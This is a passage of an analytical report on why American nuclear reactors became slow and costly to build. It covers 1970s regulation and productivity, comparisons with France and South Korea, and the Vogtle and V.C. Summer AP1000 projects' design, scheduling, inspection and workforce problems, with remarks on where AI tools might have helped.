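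Productivity dropped especially sharply between 1979 and 1980. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had suffered a partial meltdown, and the NRC responded by demanding more documentation of safe building practice. Its standards already covered how crews placed concrete and tested reinforcing bars, and during these years it also began stationing inspectors permanently at the sites. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30 percent of the containment's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and procedures interfering directly with the work. Much of the rest came from other losses of productivity and, after 1987, from a new design with a steel shell five times as thick. The 30 percent figure is rough because the researchers had to judge what caused each change. The containment's direct costs were also only 3 to 4 percent of a whole plant's.

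Their evidence also suggests that planning was poor. Interviews with craft workers indicated that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials and tools were missing, work areas were overcrowded or crews' schedules clashed. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the lost time, or about a fifth of all scheduled hours. If better planning had recovered those hours, productive time would have risen from 25 to 45 percent. But some shortages may have occurred because a rule change made the parts on site the wrong ones, so better planning probably could not have recovered all of those hours.

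### The dispute over Three Mile Island

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Two of them worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group. Its summary of the study, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, calls the United States an outlier and concludes that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. According to Pielke, the study found that American reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and completed later had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

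The second of those figures partly reflects how the groups were chosen. Suppose construction of two reactors began in 1970, and one took eight years while the other took eleven. The faster one would be grouped with the plants finished before the accident and the slower one with those finished after it. The later group would therefore contain more slow projects even if the accident had changed nothing.

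Grouping reactors by when they began avoids this problem. Those begun in 1968 and 1969 took 107 months to build, so on average they were complete before the Three Mile Island accident. Their overnight costs were already 70 percent higher than those of reactors begun two years earlier, so the accident cannot have started the increase. Regulation may still have contributed, because the rules had been tightening throughout the 1970s. A 1971 court decision over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, for example, led to revised rules that affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing.

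Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accept that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs but caution against overstating its effect, since 40 percent of American cancellations came before 1979. They also object that overnight costs leave out interest, which grows when a project is delayed. Interest does matter for what a reactor costs its owner, but overnight cost is still the better guide to how much work a rule creates, because a higher interest rate adds no construction work.

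### Interest, demand and management

Reactors begun in 1974–75 cost about $2,400 per kilowatt more in real terms, including financing, than those begun in 1966–67. The Energy Information Administration attributes three-quarters of that increase to greater quantities of labour, materials, equipment and land. High interest rates explain less of it. Inflation was so high that the real interest rate on reactor loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Interest rates did raise costs later, especially for plants begun in the mid-1970s and still unfinished after 1981.

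The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) reports that Congress's Office of Technology Assessment listed uncertain demand for electricity as a financial risk in the mid-1980s. Weak demand is a good explanation for cancellations, and it may also explain some slow construction, because a utility that no longer needs the power soon can spread its spending over more years. But weak demand alone does not lead anyone to tear out finished work.

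Management probably mattered a great deal. Utilities that ran their own construction had overnight costs about 35 percent lower than those that hired an outside manager, and their costs fell as they gained experience, while outside contractors' costs did not. The most capable utilities may have been the ones that chose to manage their own projects, so outside management may not account for the whole difference. Utilities also overestimated the savings from building larger reactors. In the agency's statistical model, a reactor 25 percent larger was 12 percent cheaper per kilowatt if it took no longer to build, but larger reactors did take longer, and the added time raised costs by more than the size saved.

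The builders of St. Lucie 2 in Florida finished it in 1983 after little more than six years, despite the Three Mile Island accident and the new rules that followed. That is hard to reconcile with the view that regulation made long delays unavoidable. Komanoff points out that several slower plants of the same period had lower real costs, so St. Lucie 2 is better evidence about speed than about cost. It suggests that rule changes did the most damage on projects whose managers were already struggling.

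### France and South Korea

France built its first large series of reactors to a standard design, typically in 65 to 90 months, and costs rose only modestly within the series. Komanoff puts the increase across the whole French programme at 3 to 4 percent a year after inflation. For American reactors the figure was 14 percent a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. The periods and accounts differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but France evidently avoided most of the American escalation. American rules can't have caused the increase that France did have. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* notes that French costs rose with each new class of reactor, which points to increasingly complex designs as the cause.

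South Korea's reported record is better still. Pielke puts the overnight cost of its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, at about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, and that of a pair begun in 1997 at $1,690. The figures come from the national utility, and Koomey and colleagues warn that nobody has independently audited them. A later group of larger reactors took 72 to 79 months to build instead of 50 to 58, partly because of a scandal over the certification of parts.

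Both countries had a different regulator and a single dominant utility that built the same design repeatedly, so it is impossible to say how much of their advantage came from steadier rules and how much from repetition. A government could copy the whole arrangement, but AI could not give an industry with dozens of utilities a single national buyer.

### Applications, rules and the authority to change them

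AI can most easily help with writing and reviewing applications. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports applicants need. In May 2025 an executive order had told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That December the NRC finished its safety review for a construction permit at TerraPower's Wyoming plant in about 18 months, rather than the 27 first scheduled. Because the commission was already working to tighter deadlines, the faster review does not measure what AI can do. TerraPower is using the older two-step process, so it will need a separate operating licence later. Since 1989 utilities have also been able to seek a single combined licence. Vogtle 3 and 4 were built under this option, but changes to the approved design can then require licence amendments.

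Faster paperwork would have helped only a little with the reactors of the 1970s, because their largest cost increases came from the design and the work on site. Better judgement about the rules could have helped more. An AI might have noticed the problem of the shared cable room at Browns Ferry before the fire, early enough for other plants to change their designs before construction. It could also estimate how much risk a proposed rule would remove and how much rework it would cause at each unfinished plant. But people who agree on both estimates can still disagree about how safe a reactor should be. In *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, Linda Cohen (1979) studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation raised costs because the regulator could not resolve certain issues.

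People and institutions decide whether to change a rule or leave it alone. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that waits for an operating licence were 9 percent longer where state participation in licensing was one standard deviation higher, though states may have intervened most in cases that were already difficult. In the second part of his series, Pielke writes that the NRC can still order design changes at plants under construction, and he wants Congress to require a finding of substantial hazard first. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 capped some NRC fees but left the basic requirement to recover costs from applicants.

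Better planning would have helped even without that reform. In the earlier example, a reactor takes ten years to build because a new rule arrives every year and delays the work by six months. If faster redesign and better scheduling cut each delay to four months, the reactor takes seven and a half years, even though the regulator changes the rules just as often.

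## Vogtle 3 and 4 and V.C. Summer: building before the design was finished

The combined licence was meant to end the constant redesign that had slowed the construction of American reactors in the 1970s. The NRC first certifies a standard design, settling most safety questions, and then licenses a utility to build and operate a plant to that design. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia and V.C. Summer 2 and 3 in South Carolina tested this approach. All four were AP1000s, a Westinghouse design that relies on gravity and natural circulation to cool the reactor in an accident, and so needs fewer pumps, valves and cables. Builders started work on all four with a certified design but without finished drawings.

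### From contract to completion or abandonment

Georgia Power owns 45.7 percent of Vogtle 3 and 4 and acted for three smaller owners. In 2008 it signed what it describes as essentially a fixed-price contract with Westinghouse and the builder Stone & Webster, under which the contractors would bear most overruns. The NRC issued Vogtle's licences in February 2012 (*Combined License Holders for New Reactors*). Spangler, Qin and colleagues (2025) give the main dates and costs for both projects in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience*.

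| Reactor | First concrete | Planned operation | Actual operation | Early estimate | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | 2016 | July 2023 | $14 billion for the pair | $31–35 billion for the pair |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | 2017 | April 2024 | as above | as above |
| Summer 2 and 3 | March and November 2013 | 2017–18 | never | $9.8 billion for the pair | $24 billion forecast for the pair |

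The first schedule was very ambitious. According to the Associated Press' *Monitor*, Vogtle 3 was due to be finished on 1 April 2016. That was 37 months after its first concrete was poured. A 2006 paper on the AP1000 had allowed 42 months, and nobody had yet completed an AP1000.

As delays grew, the owners and contractors argued over who should pay. Fox Business' *Delays pile on, cost pressure intensifies for Southern Co.'s new nuclear plant* reports that the contractors wanted roughly $1 billion from the owners. The contractors blamed the NRC for the design changes and licensing delays. The dispute went to court, and the parties settled at the end of 2015. Westinghouse became the sole prime contractor and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that William Jacobs, the state's construction monitor, told a hearing that Vogtle was only 32 percent complete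 four years after the first concrete was poured.

V.C. Summer's owners, SCANA and Santee Cooper, had by then spent over $9 billion. They abandoned the project that summer, faced with a forecast that finishing it would take until 2023 and bring the total cost to as much as $24 billion. Vogtle's owners continued with theirs. Southern Nuclear, a sister company of Georgia Power, took over management and hired the engineering firm Bechtel to build the reactors. Toshiba, Westinghouse's parent, paid Vogtle's owners $3.7 billion in 2017 dollars to be released from the project.

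### What Vogtle cost

Published totals for Vogtle differ by billions of dollars because they count different things. Spangler and colleagues put the owners' cost at $31 billion in 2024 dollars, excluding financing. They also give a total of $35 billion that includes what Westinghouse's side paid. They label that total as 2023 dollars in one place and as a mixture of years in another.

Other figures suggest both totals include financing. The Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), by consultants working for the staff of Georgia's utility regulator, puts the construction cost at about $21 billion, excluding financing and after subtracting Toshiba's payment. Adding that payment back gives about $25 billion, or roughly $11,000 per kilowatt. Spangler and colleagues cite the same figure for the overnight cost per kilowatt, so most of the remaining $10 billion is probably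 interest.

The early estimate of $14 billion included financing too. In its 2023 application to recover its costs from customers, Georgia Power put its certified share at $6.1 billion, including $1.7 billion for financing. If the other owners' costs were in proportion, about $10 billion of the early estimate was for construction alone.

| Basis | Early estimate | Final cost, including Toshiba's payment |
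|---|---|---|
| Construction only | about $10 billion | about $25 billion |
| Construction and financing | about $14 billion | about $35 billion |

On either basis, the project cost about two and a half times its estimate. These figures are mostly not adjusted for inflation. Spangler and colleagues put the overrun at about 150 percent before adjusting for inflation and 128 percent after.

### Drawings that changed during construction

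Design maturity is the share of detailed design that is finished when construction starts. A certified design can still be immature. It specifies how the safety systems work and what the main structures must withstand, but crews also need drawings of every reinforcing bar, pipe support and cable tray. Westinghouse had not finished those drawings when construction started. Matt Bowen and Rama Ponangi of Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy count more than 12,000 design changes during Vogtle's construction, according to EcoPortal's *Nuevo informe de Columbia analiza las dificultades que retrasaron la ampliación* (2026).

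Each design change can require new calculations, altered orders and rework. If the change departs from the certified design, the utility may also have to ask the NRC for a licence amendment and wait for approval.

Spangler and colleagues found 187 such requests, submitted between 2012 and 2022. They conclude that redesign and rework slowed the project, because the requests continued through almost all of construction. The dates alone can't show which requests delayed the critical path. Georgia Power complains that many were for minor changes that didn't affect safety, although from February 2012 the NRC let some of those changes go ahead after a preliminary review.

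There were about 64 design changes for every amendment request. The ratio is rough because a single request can cover several changes, but it suggests that most of the redesign did not need the NRC's permission. The NRC's rules made an unfinished design more expensive to correct, but the design would have needed correcting anyway.

Bechtel found the same problem when it audited Summer in 2016. It wrote that "the issued design is often not constructible" and recommended that people with building experience check drawings well before crews needed them. It also found that the schedule lacked detail, responsibility was split and it was unclear who made decisions. Bechtel competes for this kind of work and won the Vogtle contract the following year, so it had some reason to be harsh about the existing builders. But Georgia Power also reports that designs had to change because crews could not build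 them as drawn.

Better planning would have prevented most of this, though finishing the drawings first takes time. Vogtle 3 took 124 months from first concrete to operation. If its builders had spent three years completing the design and seven years building, the plant would have opened four months sooner. Spangler and colleagues expect the next American pair of reactors to take seven years in their moderate scenario, but that scenario assumes lessons that Vogtle's builders had not yet learned. Completing the design first would therefore have saved little or no time. It would still have saved the owners a great deal of money, because a design office costs far less to run than a building site with thousands of workers.

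If AI had let engineers complete and check the drawings in six months instead of three years, the same seven-year build would have opened Vogtle 3 in late 2020. Some drawings would have taken longer, though, because they depended on the exact dimensions of equipment that suppliers were still designing.

### The Lake Charles modules

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 as hundreds of modules that factories would make while crews prepared the site. One of the largest modules, which forms walls around the steam generators, weighs over 2.3 million pounds. Cranes lower the big modules through the open top of the building before crews close it. Working in parallel should save time, but the modules must be installed in a strict order, so one that arrives late or misshapen can delay everything that follows.

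The contractors used a new factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, that had never made nuclear-grade equipment. NRC inspectors found its quality assurance programme inadequate. Nuclear quality assurance requires records and inspections to prove that each part meets its specification, so a sound weld without the right records can be unusable until someone inspects it again. The factory had to redo work, which used up much of the time that modules should have saved. According to nuclear-news, the Columbia study concluded that the factory created lasting problems.

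The factory's trouble had both planning and physical causes. Good planners would have noticed that the whole schedule depended on an untried supplier. Before they committed to dates, they could have had the factory make a few modules and pass an inspection, or they could have arranged a second source. But the United States had few factories ready for this work, and a workforce cannot learn to build and document steel structures to nuclear standards from a plan alone. An earlier trial would have exposed the weakness when it was cheaper to fix, but the factory would still have needed time to gain experience.

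### Impossible dates and ignored warnings

Vogtle's contractors had long worked without an integrated, resource-loaded schedule, according to 2017 testimony reported in ENR's *Plan to Accelerate Georgia Nuclear Power Project Failed Badly*. Such a schedule links design, purchasing, construction and testing in a single network of tasks and assigns workers and equipment to each task, so planners can see when they will need more electricians than the site will have. Without it, nobody can calculate the critical path reliably. Four years later, the state's monitors still described a critical path that "changes from day to day", according to ENR's *Vogtle Monitors Nuke Project May Not Complete Until 2024*.

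The owners also had an incomplete view of the project. Georgia Power writes that its agreement with Westinghouse after the bankruptcy filing gave it direct access to the contractor's detailed cost and schedule information. After studying that information, the company concluded that Westinghouse's forecast dates of December 2019 and September 2020 were unachievable. A fixed-price contract gives the contractor little reason to show its customer how far behind it is, so incentives also contributed to this planning failure.

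But the owners had repeated warnings. In an early report, Jacobs questioned the April 2016 date because work had already slipped by several months, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Issues seen for new nuclear plant*. POWER Magazine's *Construction Monitor* reports that he later expected the first reactor no earlier than June 2017, and that when the official dates moved to December 2017 and 2018, he and Steven Roetger, a colleague on the regulator's staff, expected further delay. In November 2016 they testified that the contractor had completed less work than planned in recent months and fallen further behind, ENR reports.

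Vogtle's owners had promised the state that the reactors would open in November 2021 and November 2022. The clearest warning that they would be late came in 2018, when the Vogtle Monitoring Group spent about three months comparing planned with actual rates of work. It forecast that Vogtle 3 would open between August and December 2022 with no allowance for surprises, or about March 2023 with one, and that Vogtle 4 would open a year later. The reactors opened in July 2023 and April 2024. The group published this account in 2023, and some of its notes on the allowance postdate the original review, so its forecast may look a little better than it did at the time. But in June 2020 the group publicly told regulators that the owners were "highly unlikely" to meet their deadlines (S&P Global 2020). Southern Company, Georgia Power's parent, still expected to be on time.

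Georgia Power says that it chose an aggressive schedule to keep people focused, and that managers kept using one after they knew they couldn't meet the promised dates. The monitors thought this slowed the project. To show progress on testing, managers had crews pull single cables to particular equipment before most of the cables were ready. When crews later pulled the rest, they often damaged the first cables, broke open fire seals and had to rework the trays. Construction cost $4 billion more than the 2018 forecast of $17.1 billion. Apart from the effects of the pandemic, the monitors attributed nearly all of that overrun to such practices and others, including overstaffing.

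That estimate is probably too precise, since nobody knows what the work would have cost under a realistic schedule. The monitors also suspected that the company's 2018 forecast was low because the company was determined to finish the plant. The regulator had approved continued construction partly because of that forecast and its dates, so a pessimistic forecast might have ended the project.

AI could have produced a detailed schedule and updated it every night, which would have improved on what the contractors had. A more accurate completion date would have helped much less, because the owners already had one. It would have sped up construction only if managers had accepted it and stopped taking work out of order.

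### Inspection records and failed tests

Before a reactor can load fuel, its owner must show that the builders met the criteria in its licence, which requires many inspections and records. Southern Nuclear was not tracking these records separately, and at the end of 2021 it discovered a backlog of 26,000 incomplete ones at Vogtle 3. By the following May about 11,000 were left, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Jacobs told regulators that the builders should have completed the records as they did the work. Completing them late is slow because the work to be inspected may be behind other equipment, and if it is faulty, crews have to undo anything built on top of it. The monitors add that managers had counted work as complete before it was inspected, so the reports also overstated progress.

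In December 2020 Southern Nuclear found a pattern of electrical cables installed too close together. American builders should have known to avoid this, because the Browns Ferry fire had exposed the danger. The company investigated, found about 600 faults in 64 rooms, and blamed poor enforcement of construction standards.

Georgia Power's share of the cost was about $30 million for correcting the electrical faults and clearing the records, and $165 million for the resulting delay. According to a press report quoted in *Bad News Vogtle #3 and #4 Yet Again* (Bradley 2022), missing documents alone delayed the project by three to six months, at a cost of $920 million. That figure presumably includes other costs from the same months.

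In hot functional testing, operators heat and pressurise the plant without nuclear fuel to see whether its systems work. At Vogtle 3 this began in April 2021, 18 weeks later than forecast, mainly because builders finished the systems late, according to ENR's *As Vogtle's 2021 In-Service Deadline Approaches, Finish Line Slips Further Away*. The monitors then reported widespread equipment problems, and damage to finished systems from unauthorised test methods.

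Some of these delays came from a lack of information, because a new plant has faults that only testing can reveal. The damage from unauthorised methods was avoidable, and the backlog of records was the most preventable problem. Simple software could have counted the open records each week, and AI that compared photographs with drawings might have caught many of the badly placed cables while they were still easy to move. Managers would still have needed to stop work in the affected rooms despite pressure to stay on schedule.

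### A planning failure or a lost industry

In their November 2026 study, Bowen and Ponangi identified two primary sources of delay in Jacobs's testimony besides the unrealistic schedule. Private companies failed to meet the NRC's quality requirements, and Westinghouse started with too little of the design finished and then changed the design. The schedule and the unfinished design were planning problems, and the quality failures were at least partly a planning problem too. Jacobs followed the project from before its approval and had no stake in the contract dispute. But he worked for the regulator's staff and watched one project closely, so his testimony is better evidence of what went wrong at Vogtle than of whether an experienced industry would have avoided it.

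Georgia Power emphasises the lack of an established nuclear construction industry. No American utility had begun and finished a new reactor in decades, so Vogtle needed new suppliers, and many of its workers and managers had never built a reactor. The company had a motive to make this argument, since it was asking customers to pay, but the argument is partly right. Spangler and colleagues report acute shortages of qualified craft labour at both sites and fabrication delays among dozens of suppliers around the world.

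The monitors also cite a cause the builders could not control, the loss of other AP1000 orders. Between 2007 and 2009, American utilities applied for licences for seven pairs of AP1000s, and Westinghouse expected to spread the cost of engineering and of the module factory across them. The utilities behind the other five pairs suspended or withdrew their plans, and after Summer's owners gave up, Vogtle was the only project left.

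The pandemic was also beyond their control, but it accounts for little of the seven-year delay. The Vogtle Monitoring Group, using the company's own estimate, attributes at most four months to it.

Inexperience cannot explain the whole delay either. The first AP1000s in China, which had an active nuclear industry, also took about nine years, roughly twice as long as planned. This suggests that the immature design caused much of the delay. The American companies also made many mistakes that they could have avoided without veteran reactor builders, such as failing to count inspection records and not taking seriously a monitor's warning that their dates were impossible.

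According to US Department of Energy figures quoted by Spangler and colleagues, Vogtle 4 cost about 20 percent less than Vogtle 3, its key tests took 38 to 76 percent less time, and requests for engineering help fell by about half. By then workers had more experience, the drawings were more complete, and managers had dropped some of the practices that the monitors criticised. The improvement is good evidence that much of Vogtle 3's trouble was temporary, but it does not separate the benefit of experience from that of better management.

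None of these accounts estimates how much of the delay each explanation covers. On the available evidence, avoidable failures of design, scheduling and supervision seem to account for more of it, and the loss of the industry made each of them slower to fix. The two explanations overlap, because a country that stops building reactors loses experienced schedulers, inspectors and design managers as well as welders. AI might do much of the work of the first three, but welders would still have to learn on the job.

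### The renewed certification and Summer's possible restart

POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026) reports that the NRC updated and renewed the AP1000's certification in October 2026, incorporating lessons from Vogtle. Builders of the next AP1000 will also have a completed design, and Bowen and Ponangi expect this to prevent many of the purchasing and construction problems that Vogtle had. They still advise owners to have a complete and verified plan before construction starts.

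Summer could be an early test of that advice. Spangler and colleagues reported discussions in 2025 about restarting the project, now that Vogtle's builders had worked through many of the design's first problems. The NRC's summary of projects with combined licences includes Vogtle but not Summer, so a restart would probably need a new licence. Engineers would also have to find out which of the structures and equipment left since 2017 are still usable, and some of this would require inspection and testing.

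## Vogtle after 2018: adding workers to a crowded site

By 2019 engineers had finished most of the design for Vogtle 3 and 4. Much of the remaining work was installing pipe, conduit and cable, which pipefitters and electricians had to do by hand. Hiring more of them was the obvious way to catch up, and at first the state's monitors also thought the site was short of workers. In June 2018 they estimated that Bechtel would have to hire roughly 400 more electricians and 700 more pipefitters to meet the owners' accelerated schedule, according to ENR's *Plant Vogtle Needs Hundreds More Craft Workers to Meet Schedule*. By the end of March 2020 about 9,000 people worked at the site, and the project was still falling behind schedule.

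### The April 2019 baseline

In April 2019 Southern Nuclear adopted a new baseline, the schedule it would measure progress against. The company aimed to open the reactors in May 2021 and May 2022, six months before the dates promised to the state.

Such a schedule depends heavily on installation rates, the hours of labour needed for each foot of cable or pipe. Suppose 50 electricians working 40 hours a week have 60,000 feet of cable to install. They need 15 weeks at 0.5 hours per foot and 24 weeks at 0.8 hours per foot. A planner can therefore shorten the schedule by nine weeks just by assuming the faster rate.

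In *Direct Testimony of Don Grace* (2019), Donald Grace of the Vogtle Monitoring Group compared the baseline's rates with what crews had achieved since October 2017. He concluded that most materials were taking considerably more labour than the baseline assumed, and he saw no sign that crews could improve enough. The public copy blacks out the rates but gives the totals for Vogtle 3 from April to September 2019.

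| Vogtle 3, April to September 2019 | Labour hours |
|---|---|
| Work planned | 2.04 million |
| Work completed, valued at the planned rates | 1.51 million |
| Hours actually worked | 2.30 million |

Crews worked 13 percent more hours than planned but completed 26 percent less work, so the shortfall did not come from too few hours of labour. Each planned hour of work took 1.53 actual hours, a ratio the monitors call the cost performance index. The index reflects unrealistic planned rates as well as waste on site. The baseline also assumed no rework, although the Vogtle Monitoring Group reports that more than 60 percent of component tests were failing, and it did not allow for absenteeism at four times the industry norm.

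Extra labour appears to have added little to monthly output. Between May and September, hours worked rose by 53 percent but completed work rose by only 16 percent, so each additional hour produced work planned to take about 15 minutes. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because April had about as few hours as May and the least work completed per hour of the six months.

Southern Nuclear had a financial reason to accept some waste. It estimated that each month of delay cost about $100 million, and it assumed that finishing sooner would save more than it lost through lower productivity. In Grace's forecasts, the final cost rose by about $680 million when the index worsened from 1.25 to 1.50. That equals the cost of roughly seven months of delay, so rushing would have saved money overall if it had brought the opening forward by more than that.

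Adding workers does not seem to have brought the opening forward at all. In August 2021 Southern Nuclear expected to finish Vogtle 3 in June 2022, and by October it expected September 2022. ENR's *Vogtle Monitors* quotes William Jacobs, the state's construction monitor, as finding that the completion date was slipping by nearly a month for every month worked. Between January 2021 and February 2022 the project spent $2.6 billion, yet the estimated cost of the remaining work rose by $0.2 billion. By then much of the work was correcting earlier work.

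### The workforce cut of April 2020

In April 2020 Georgia Power announced that it would cut the Vogtle workforce by about 20 percent. Power Magazine's *Vogtle Workforce Reduced by 20%, but Other Projects Strong in March* estimated the cut at about 1,800 people. The pandemic was the immediate reason, but the company also cited existing problems with productivity. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the company expected the remaining workers to be more productive, less tired and absent less often.

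If crowding had been the main problem, the index should have fallen afterwards. The earlier figures below come from Grace's June 2020 *Direct Testimony of Donald N. Grace P.E*, and the later ones from the November 2020 testimony of the same title.

| Hours worked per planned hour of work | Vogtle 3 | Vogtle 4 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to mid-March 2020 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| April to September 2020 | 1.65 | 1.36 |

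Productivity worsened at Vogtle 3 and improved slightly at Vogtle 4. The first row is an average of weekly figures that counts quiet and busy weeks equally, so the small improvement at Vogtle 4 may not be real.

In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, Southern Company's management told investors that the cut had reduced crowding and increased efficiency, but that production had fallen short of expectations. The efficiency claim is hard to reconcile with Vogtle 3's figures. Georgia Power itself cited the cut as one reason it had set aside more money for poor productivity.

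The pandemic makes Vogtle a poor test of adding workers to a crowded site. *Direct Testimony of Stephen E. Kuczynski and Aaron P. Abramovitz*, the two executives' account from October 2020, reports more than 1,000 positive tests and about 6,600 periods of isolation among workers. A crew might have to stop halfway through a task because one member fell ill. The work left at Vogtle 3 was also getting harder.

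The best evidence that crowding mattered comes from Vogtle 4. Managers moved many of its electricians to Vogtle 3, and Grace found that those who stayed were more productive at first because they had more room. Vogtle 4 still progressed more slowly than its managers had planned. They had aimed to complete 1.7 percent of direct construction a month from July, but averaged 1.1 percent over the next three months.

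### Why each extra worker adds less

Trade stacking means having several trades work in the same space at once, so they obstruct one another. An electrician on a ladder blocks the pipefitter's route, and nobody can work nearby while a crew tests a pipe under pressure. Vogtle's main buildings were especially cramped. The Vogtle Monitoring Group notes that Westinghouse originally designed them for a 600-megawatt reactor, then fitted the 1,102-megawatt AP1000 into the same space. Towards the end of the job, subcontractors also needed access to install insulation, ventilation and fire protection.

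Hiring also spreads supervisors and planners more thinly. If a foreman's crew grows from eight to sixteen, each worker gets half as much attention, and mistakes go unnoticed for longer. Vogtle's planners aimed to keep 13 weeks of work ready for crews to start but never had more than three to six. Southern Nuclear kept hiring anyway, and the monitors saw people standing idle whenever they walked the site.

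Newcomers need training, often from the most productive people on the job. Suppose a site has 100 experienced workers and hires 20 more. If each newcomer works at half speed for the first month and takes up a quarter of an experienced worker's time, the site pays 20 more people that month and gains the output of five experienced workers. Vogtle's electricians also had to learn complicated rules for separating safety cables. The monitors thought the company should have trained them, their supervisors and the inspectors well before the work began.

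The effect of fatigue is harder to measure. In *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980), the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, concluded that a crew working 60 hours a week for more than about two months would finish later than the same crew working 40. That requires average output per hour to fall by more than a third. The figures came largely from one company's projects and are more than 45 years old. In *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity*, Thomas and Raynar (1997) studied four industrial projects and found losses in hourly output of only 10 to 15 percent in 50- and 60-hour weeks. With a 15 percent loss, a 60-hour week produces as much as 51 normal hours, so overtime would still shorten the job.

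Thomas and Raynar attributed the loss mainly to the difficulty of supplying materials, tools and information fast enough for the longer week. If they are right, part of what looks like fatigue is a planning problem. But they studied only four projects, and longer weeks do tire workers.

Figures for crowding are even less reliable. The Mechanical Contractors Association of America advises contractors to assume productivity losses of 10, 20 or 30 percent for minor, average or severe trade stacking. These percentages come from experienced contractors' judgement rather than measurements, and contractors have a reason to prefer high figures because they use them to claim compensation.

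Rushing can also cause rework when crews do tasks out of sequence. At Vogtle, electricians ran conduit and cable through one area and connected the equipment before pipefitters arrived to install a pipe planned for the same space. Engineers had to reroute the pipe, which delayed parts of three systems. Grace thought that checking the plant's 3-D model would have prevented this.

Fire seals caused a similar problem. A seal closes the hole where cables pass through a wall, so crews can't install it until the last cable is in place. Vogtle 3 needed 1,873 seals before hot functional testing, but crews installed an average of only 13 a week between July and October 2020, according to *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Steven D. Roetger, William R. Jacobs, Jr* (2020).

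Dividing unfinished systems created still more work. When crews could not finish a system on time, managers divided it so that testers could start on the completed part. The number of pieces at Vogtle 3 grew from 105 to 159, and by the end of October 2020 testers had received only 42 of them. During eight weeks that autumn, the project closed more than 1,700 work packages, the sets of instructions and records for individual jobs. The number still open fell by only 189 because the project also added more than 1,500 new ones.

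### The crew size beyond which the job slows down

Extra workers slow a job once they add less output than everyone else loses. In an invented example, a building needs 3,000 weeks of work by electricians with plenty of room. Each additional electrician gets in the others' way, so with N electricians, each one produces 1 − N/400 of a full week's work. Their combined weekly output is N × (1 − N/400).

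| Electricians | Output of each | Combined weekly output | Weeks to finish | Weeks of wages paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 75 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 150 | 62.5% | 94 | 32 | 4,800 |
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 30 | 6,000 |
| 250 | 37.5% | 94 | 32 | 8,000 |
| 300 | 25% | 75 | 40 | 12,000 |

The job goes fastest with 200 electricians. A crew of 300 takes as long as a crew of 100 and costs three times as much. Adding electricians becomes a very expensive way to save time well before it starts to slow the job down. Going from 150 to 200 saves two weeks and adds 1,200 worker-weeks of wages.

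Managers can easily miss the point at which adding workers starts to slow the job. With 250 electricians, everyone still gets something done each day, so it is hard to see that the job would go faster with 200.

The straight-line loss is an assumption, and a real site might have plenty of room up to some number of workers and then suddenly become congested. The public figures also don't show that Vogtle passed its own turning point. Hours worked and work completed both rose between May and September 2019, which suggests that the extra labour was still helping. Grace told regulators that more workers could shorten the schedule, but "only to a point".

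### What better sequencing could recover

Sequencing can reduce crowding without removing anyone, for example by sending the pipefitters to another floor while the electricians work. Suppose this halves the time electricians spend in one another's way or waiting for other trades, so that each produces 1 − N/800 of a full week's work. The original 200 electricians would then finish in 20 weeks instead of 30. The fastest crew would now be 400 electricians, who would finish in 15 weeks, half the previous minimum. Adding electricians beyond 400 would still slow the job down.

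The largest visible opportunity to save time at Vogtle 3 came late in the project. American reactors typically take six months from the start of hot functional testing to the start of fuel loading, but Vogtle 3 took 18. The Vogtle Monitoring Group blames the delay largely on the inspection backlog and the misplaced cables. Better sequencing would not have saved the full 12 months, because managers began testing before the plant was ready, and a properly prepared test would have started later.

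AI could help manage the number of tasks. In February 2020 the schedule still contained more than 60,000 tasks, far too many for people to rearrange by hand each time a delivery was late or a test failed. Southern Nuclear already had Primavera, a scheduling program that many large projects use. But the company entered resources only for construction crews, and only in broad categories, so it could not use the program to check whether the plan was feasible.

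Managers also overrode the schedule's calculations by fixing dates by hand. Roetger and Jacobs counted two such dates in Vogtle 3's schedule in late June 2020 and 121 by the end of August, as managers tried to keep major milestones on schedule. A faster AI scheduler would also have produced an impossible plan if it had to use those 121 dates.

Automatic progress tracking might have helped more, because managers sometimes did not know how much work crews had finished. In October 2020 a correction removed 54,000 hours of electrical work that the project had wrongly counted as complete. Vogtle 3's electrical work went from about two weeks ahead of the schedule for a November 2021 opening to more than two weeks behind. The photo-checking software that might have caught the misplaced cables could also have caught some of this error earlier.

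Westinghouse demonstrated AI scheduling only in a simulation, where crews follow the plan and completed tasks stay completed, so the demonstration doesn't establish how much time such tools would save on a working site. Even a perfect schedule at Vogtle would have had to leave the seals until after the cables, keep people away from pressure tests and give tired electricians time to rest.

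## The same reactor built again in China, and other repeated builds

China began building AP1000s four years before the United States. Its builders had a different regulator, cheaper labour and an active nuclear industry, but still finished about four years late. Spangler and colleagues give the durations from first concrete to commercial operation.

| Reactor | First concrete | Commercial operation | Planned duration | Actual duration |
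|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | April 2009 | September 2018 | 4.5 years | 9.4 years |
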